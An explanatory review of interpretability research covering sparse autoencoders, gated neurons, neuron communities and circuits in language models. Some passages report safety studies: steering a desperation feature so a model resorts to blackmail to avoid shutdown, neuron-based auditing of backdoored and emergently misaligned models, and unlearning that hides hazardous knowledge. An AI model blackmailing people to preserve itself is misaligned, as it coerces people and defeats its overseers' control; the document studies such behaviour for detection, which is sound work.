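The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has, and that number largely determines how specific each feature is. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million features, two in a dictionary of four million, and eleven in one of 34 million. In this process, called feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. This can lower its reconstruction error because each narrower feature can match the activations it covers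 more closely.

Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that indicate a word's first letter. In one SAE, the "starts with L" feature had split into one for capital L and one for lowercase. A probe using both features detected words beginning with L noticeably better than a probe using only one.

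### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a worse problem, which they call feature absorption. It arises when one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Suppose, for illustration, that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) on "snake" and (1, 1) on "short", which has both properties.

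A dictionary with these two directions encodes "short" as (1, 1), with an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the second direction changes to (0.71, 0.71), the code for "short" becomes (0, 1.41), which reduces L0 to 1 and the L1 penalty to 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly and encode "snake" the same way, so training favours the second. In the second dictionary, the "starts with S" feature is active on "snake" but not on "short".

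Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

They then found the "short" case in a real SAE with about 16,000 features. Its "starts with S" feature is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a narrower feature for that word is active. The narrower feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the narrower feature is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature,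 ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

All of the hundreds of SAEs tested showed absorption, and the rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect a behaviour. A feature for deception could look right on every example a researcher inspects and still be inactive on kinds of deception that narrower features have absorbed.

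### No single correct dictionary

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether SAE features are complete and atomic.

One test of an SAE's completeness is to insert features from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the dictionary now represents the same information twice. Features that improved the reconstruction mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore miss some things entirely. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to "make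 sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries have a different fault. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could learn six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one could learn all nine combinations and use just one for each, such as "blue square". The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, so training favours it, though it contains no new information.

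To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what the larger dictionary had learned. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

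### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns are not unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

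Since features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained from different random seeds by pairing their features to maximise average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, so any single training run misses concepts that another would find.

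In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a close match appears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder vectors had to match.

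The proportions depend on the type of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK is a version of TopK that must also work with fewer active features.

| SAE type | Average L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
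| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is by far the most reproducible but has the worst reconstructions. Longer training doesn't remove TopK's instability, which levels off at about 8% of features after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features are numerous but matter less than the stable ones. They are active less than half as often and tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

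Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, many pairs of axes describe the same plane equally well, and each training run may settle on its own pair. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane, SAEs found the other 80 again with nearly every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Unstable features in real models may not all arise this way. Where they do, the subspace is the unit that researchers can reproduce, and the individual directions depend partly on chance during training.

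### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A good score on the usual tests is weaker evidence for an SAE than it seems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

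For real activations, whose true features are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well a single feature could detect a concept (0.69 against 0.72). The restricted SAEs did about as well as the ordinary ones on targeted editing of facts (0.73 against 0.72).

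The restricted SAEs were only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which leaves room for a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6 and explained variance to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE. Fixed directions could still match an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with one feature, presumably because some of 73,728 random features will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

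Stability across seeds is harder to achieve by luck, because two sets of random directions in a space this large would have almost no close matches. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

### Tests on practical tasks

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some task outside interpretability. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks not used in training. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which has more freedom to fit accidental patterns in its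 training data.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on the new prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given an SAE's reconstructions, so the SAEs had discarded some relevant information.

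Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because other groups had similar results, including the *AxBench* comparison, and not because of one task alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple baselines could match SAEs in settings where SAEs had at first looked promising.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's demonstrations in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee.

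Other features fit their labels less well. One in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Layer 18 alone has five coffee features with different labels. The researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label, but the feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at twice that strength. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

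Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked these cases, so the cases don't show how common the failures are. They are also stronger evidence against the labels than against the features. The "coff" feature behaves consistently when researchers read it and when they change it, and a better label would have predicted both. But a researcher with 32,768 features per layer depends on automatic labels to find anything.

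### Discovery and better training

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests mostly evaluate them on tasks meant for linear probes. A probe will usually be better once a researcher has a concept and labelled examples, but SAEs are meant for the stage before that. While preparing their own experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also expose such flaws, which weakens the argument somewhat.

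Anthropic's researchers use SAEs in this exploratory way to study transcripts of worrying behaviour. They look for important active features, then use those features to monitor other transcripts, according to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal research notes. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. When a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. However,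 they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary SAE's features.

New training objectives address absorption directly. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. If "starts with S" is in a small inner dictionary and "short" is not, the "starts with S" feature has to be active on "short" too. Smith and colleagues, though pessimistic, thought this approach had made substantial progress against absorption. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs still recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features, but those features occurred independently, so there was no absorption to fix.

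### Predicting which features will steer

Researchers label a feature mainly by the texts on which it is active, but these are weak evidence of its effect on the output. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes two features that respond to the colour green, both from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both are active when a model is asked the colour of grass, but only one of them changes the answer when suppressed, from green to red.

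The two features have different effects because they influence different later features. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and suppressing that feature does change the answer when the model is asked for the hex code for green.

To see whether this works more generally, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could steer the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the right one's position from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom), so guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activate each feature, the score was 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words each feature directly promotes lowered it to 0.446, and adding the downstream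 features as well lowered it to 0.355. This is a modest improvement, and the test was small.

Anthropic also tried the method on several features related to desperation, in a scenario where an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail anyone in this scenario. Only one of these features connected to features about acting on desperation, while the rest connected to features about discussing it. Amplifying that one made the model resort to blackmail, and amplifying any of the others had no effect.

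## The case for the network's own neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a second model, and its features change with its size, design and random seed. In 2026 several groups returned to the MLP neurons that these features were meant to replace. They argue that only a few neurons matter for any one prediction, and that short descriptions capture what most neurons do. If so, researchers can interpret a language model without training a second one. An explanation built from neurons also has no reconstruction error, because the language model itself computes with them.

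### What a gated neuron computes

Most of the new evidence concerns the gated neurons in the Llama and Qwen models, a design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them read the residual stream x, and the third writes to it:

activation a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

contribution to the residual stream = a × w_out

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The first factor is therefore a gate that determines whether the neuron does much. The second factor, the input, sets the activation's sign and much of its size.

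Suppose the gate's reading is 3 and the input's reading is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, and multiplying it by 2 gives an activation of about 5.7. If the input's reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If the gate's reading is −3, the activation is less than 0.3 in size whether the input's reading is 2 or −2.

In *GLUScope*, which describes a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that the gate and the input can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. One neuron that Arora and colleagues found in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B has strongly negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations occur, less cleanly, on what seem to be verb forms meaning "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A researcher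 who ignored the sign would call this neuron polysemantic. Many researchers now describe the two signs, or poles, separately.

It also matters whether one measures before or after the down-projection, the matrix formed by the w_out vectors of all the neurons in a block. Before it, each neuron has its own activation. After it, the contributions of all the neurons are added together in the coordinates of the residual stream, which are not a privileged basis. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and a w_out of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) writes (2, −2, 2, 2), which spreads its single activation across four coordinates, and every other active neuron in the block adds to the same four.

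### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had mostly used the MLP's output, after the down-projection. Arora and colleagues measured both before and after the down-projection in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. For each of four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", they used 300 pairs of prompts to estimate each unit's effect on the logit difference. They kept the units with the largest estimates and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

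Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. So neurons performed poorly in earlier circuit research largely because researchers measured MLP outputs instead of activations.

SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. The remaining gap came from the method of estimating effects. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. It is noisy in deep models, and here it took ten backward passes through the network. Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching, or RelP, which takes one:

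attribution = (activation on the prompt − activation on the paired prompt) × gradient of m in a linearised model

The linearised model treats each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier, fixed at its value on that prompt. For example, when the input to SiLU is 3, SiLU multiplies it by 0.95, so RelP uses 0.95 as the constant. RelP also halves the gradient wherever a gate multiplies an input, because the effect would otherwise be counted twice. The linearised model is used only to rank the neurons, and the ablation tests run on the original model.

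With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, as good as an SAE circuit of the same size. The hundredfold difference between activations and outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, where neurons performed nearly as well as SAE features.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The study covered only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb kept working throughout. Agreement in template sentences is also among the cleanest tasks in the field.

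Arora and colleagues therefore tried a harder task, answering questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing that example gave 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

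These interventions are good evidence that individual neurons can carry a step of reasoning. They are weaker evidence that whole circuits are readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, based on their descriptions. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether researchers misread the evidence for superposition

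A small circuit is of limited use if its neurons are polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had been wrong to attribute polysemanticity to superposition.

Part of the argument is historical. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. This circuit was the original example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

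Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than showing the packing of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

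For language models, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as a different explanation of polysemanticity. A neuron acquires related uses one after another during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated. Recursive generalization connects the concepts that share a neuron through a chain of intermediate uses, whereas under superposition a researcher can learn almost nothing about one of those concepts from another.

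The retraining result is the strongest part of this argument. It shows that one famous case of messy neurons had an ordinary, fixable cause, but that case was in an image network, and language models may differ. Recursive generalization also risks explaining too much, because almost any two concepts can be related through enough intermediate steps. Following neurons through training would test whether the intermediate uses came first. Cammarata has done this informally and reports that the pattern holds in every case that could be checked.

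Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If that is right, the neurons can be legible even though the residual stream connecting them is not, and SAEs trained on the residual stream address a real problem.

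### Counting a neuron's jobs

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, but the criteria changed as well.

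The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what the researcher counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and says the figure is there mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a number. Cammarata calls it a broad pointer, and it would be a mistake to treat it as more than a rough guide.

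Researchers can also interpret a neuron by its effect on the output instead of by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", which connects these otherwise unrelated triggers but does not appear in the neuron's automatic description.

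Shone and Dunlap find that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This way of counting avoids some of the arguments about which triggers are related, though someone still has to judge whether the concepts in the output are related. The low rate is also partly a result of how neurons work, since a neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector.

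### Testing neurons in a larger model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) quantify these claims for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block is divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested sparsity by setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over tokens. A loss of 2.0, for example, would have risen by 0.058, making the correct token about 6% less probable on a typical prediction. The remaining neurons differ from token to token, so the result does not mean that the model could do without nine tenths of its neurons.

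The average rise of 0.058 could also come from large effects on a few tokens. It would be the same if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the right token became 330 times less probable on the other 1%.

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all their effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

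Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one of these, the detection test, a judge model reads a description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, nearly all random text is about something unrelated. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test of whether the description is precise.

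The simulation test is more demanding, because a model has to predict the neuron's activation token by token from the description. Tigges and colleagues found that these simulated activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be restored, that would mean repairing about 58. The figure covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues concentrated on these because they find that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Their descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

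The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is hard to do with a description that only fits the examples it came from.

### How the number of neurons grows with size

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models still need more neurons, because the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share shrinks.

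| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post also finds that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a part of each block that processes every token, because Tigges and colleagues did not ablate it. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18% under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss.

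Some of the tidiness may also come from the router's sorting. Expert neurons look very selective on the tokens they receive, but the router has already sorted those tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not carry over, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on what the token is.

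These figures are consistent with the agreement result, because keeping the loss low on all text is a much larger task than making one verb agree. But they show that "sparse" can still mean hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token.

### Communities of neurons

If neurons are to be units of explanation, the same ones should also recur when the model does the same thing, which a small circuit for one prompt doesn't guarantee. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, also from Goodfire, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for recurring groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and used a clustering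 algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities.

They tested each community on new prompts, using KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original ones (zero means they are identical). Removing the community from a set of layers must change the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7), and so must removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers. Keeping the community and removing nearly all the others must leave the prediction almost unchanged (at most 0.2). In the last two tests, a few neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts stay on.

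One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It consists of six of the 86,016 neurons in six layers. Removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons gave 0.053.

The six neurons are partly interchangeable. With the rest removed, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, and keeping the right two worked nearly as well as keeping all six. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Neurons in other communities are less interchangeable. In one community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

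Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% when Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities. Passing required accounting for the contribution of at least one layer, not the whole prediction. When they required at least twelve layers, the share of prompts fell to 3.3%. Of the communities they classified, 42.3% fell under common phrases such as "each other" and 3.7% under retrieval and computation.

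An automatic search can find reusable groups of neurons, but this one found none on roughly nine prompts in ten. Shilov and colleagues warn against treating its success rate as an upper limit, because their method looks only at the last token position and each clustering run puts a neuron in only one group, though a neuron may well take part in several mechanisms. The groups it did find mostly concern wording, grammar and formatting. Evidence of this kind is still missing for behaviours such as refusing a request or adopting a character.

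### Ordinary text and unusual behaviour

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, presses a related objection against both Goodfire pieces. Researchers want to understand models largely in order to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. A description that works on familiar text may fail on exactly the inputs that cause trouble. The post asks what text Goodfire used and proposes harder kinds, including jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely.

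The objection is a good one, especially against the sparsity result. If a model relies on weak activations mainly in rare situations, zeroing them will hardly change its average loss on ordinary text. Goodfire's agents wrote text to drive neurons past their usual maximum, which partly answers the objection because it goes beyond the corpus. But that text tests whether a description identifies what activates a neuron most, and a jailbreak need not activate any neuron to an extreme.

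*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence from safety problems. Shone and Dunlap chose each neuron by what activates it and what it writes, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

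Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, and some had emergent misalignment. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

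## The case for circuits

Two language models could both complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and both have an active Texas feature at the last word. The first might use this feature to look up the capital, while the second has memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", and its Texas feature has no effect on the answer. A list of active features would look the same for both, so a researcher has to know which units influence which others to tell them apart. Advocates of circuits therefore hold that only the connections between units show how a model computes an answer, although directions and features can show what it represents.

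*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph and a circuit as a subgraph of it. The nodes are parts of the model, which can be of any size, and the edges represent how one part influences another.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most searches follow roughly the same steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". One prompt is the clean input and the other is the corrupted input. Choose a metric m, usually the logit difference.
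2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activation of every node.
3. Score each node by how much m changes when the node takes its corrupted value during the clean run.
4. Score each edge in the same way, changing the node's value only where it reaches one particular later node.
5. Discard the nodes and edges whose scores fall below a chosen threshold.
6. Test the faithfulness and completeness of what remains on new prompts, and change individual parts to see whether the output changes as predicted.

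For step 3, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of m at the clean value

The estimate can fail when there is a threshold between the two values. For example, m might stay at zero until a node's value passes 2, then rise by one for each further unit. Moving the node from 1 to 4 would raise m by 2, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at ten evenly spaced values from 4 down to 1.3. Seven of these are above 2, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues found the single-gradient estimate accurate for most sparse features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

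### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit comes from a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, fills in a missing name. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. For the corrupted inputs, the researchers used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

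"Interpretability in the Wild: A Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small" worked backwards from the model's output with path patching, which changes an attention head's output only along chosen routes. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The paper found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to this position |
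| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | produce the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | the last word | pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | the last word | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
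| Negative name mover heads | the last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | the last word | copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

The researchers tested these roles separately. To check that the three name mover heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

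How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a query vector at the current position matches a key vector at the earlier one. The four S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries using two pieces of information, the repeated name and its position, and position has the larger effect. The model is largely passing along a pointer to the first "John". A researcher who only probed the last word for the name "John" could find it and miss the more influential position signal.

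The circuit also suggested a way to cause errors. If the model eliminates whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model gave the wrong name the higher probability from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

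When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference was still 87% of the original. But a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about as well on this measure. The researchers found the backup heads only when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads had taken over.

They therefore set a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The two stayed close when the researchers chose the heads at random or removed a whole group. When they searched for the heads that would separate the two most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit explains well how the model normally solves the task, but leaves out other ways the model can solve it. The study also left the MLP blocks alone, though the model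 cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed.

Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main parts when asked (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). If an AI agent rediscovers it, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent can find circuits for itself.

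### Circuits made of sparse features

An attention head does many unrelated jobs on different kinds of text, so its role in one circuit is a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Marks and colleagues looked for narrower parts. They used SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and rewrote each activation x as

x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is the error. Every active feature becomes a node in the graph, and so does every error. Keeping the errors means that the graph accounts for the whole activation, including whatever the SAE missed.

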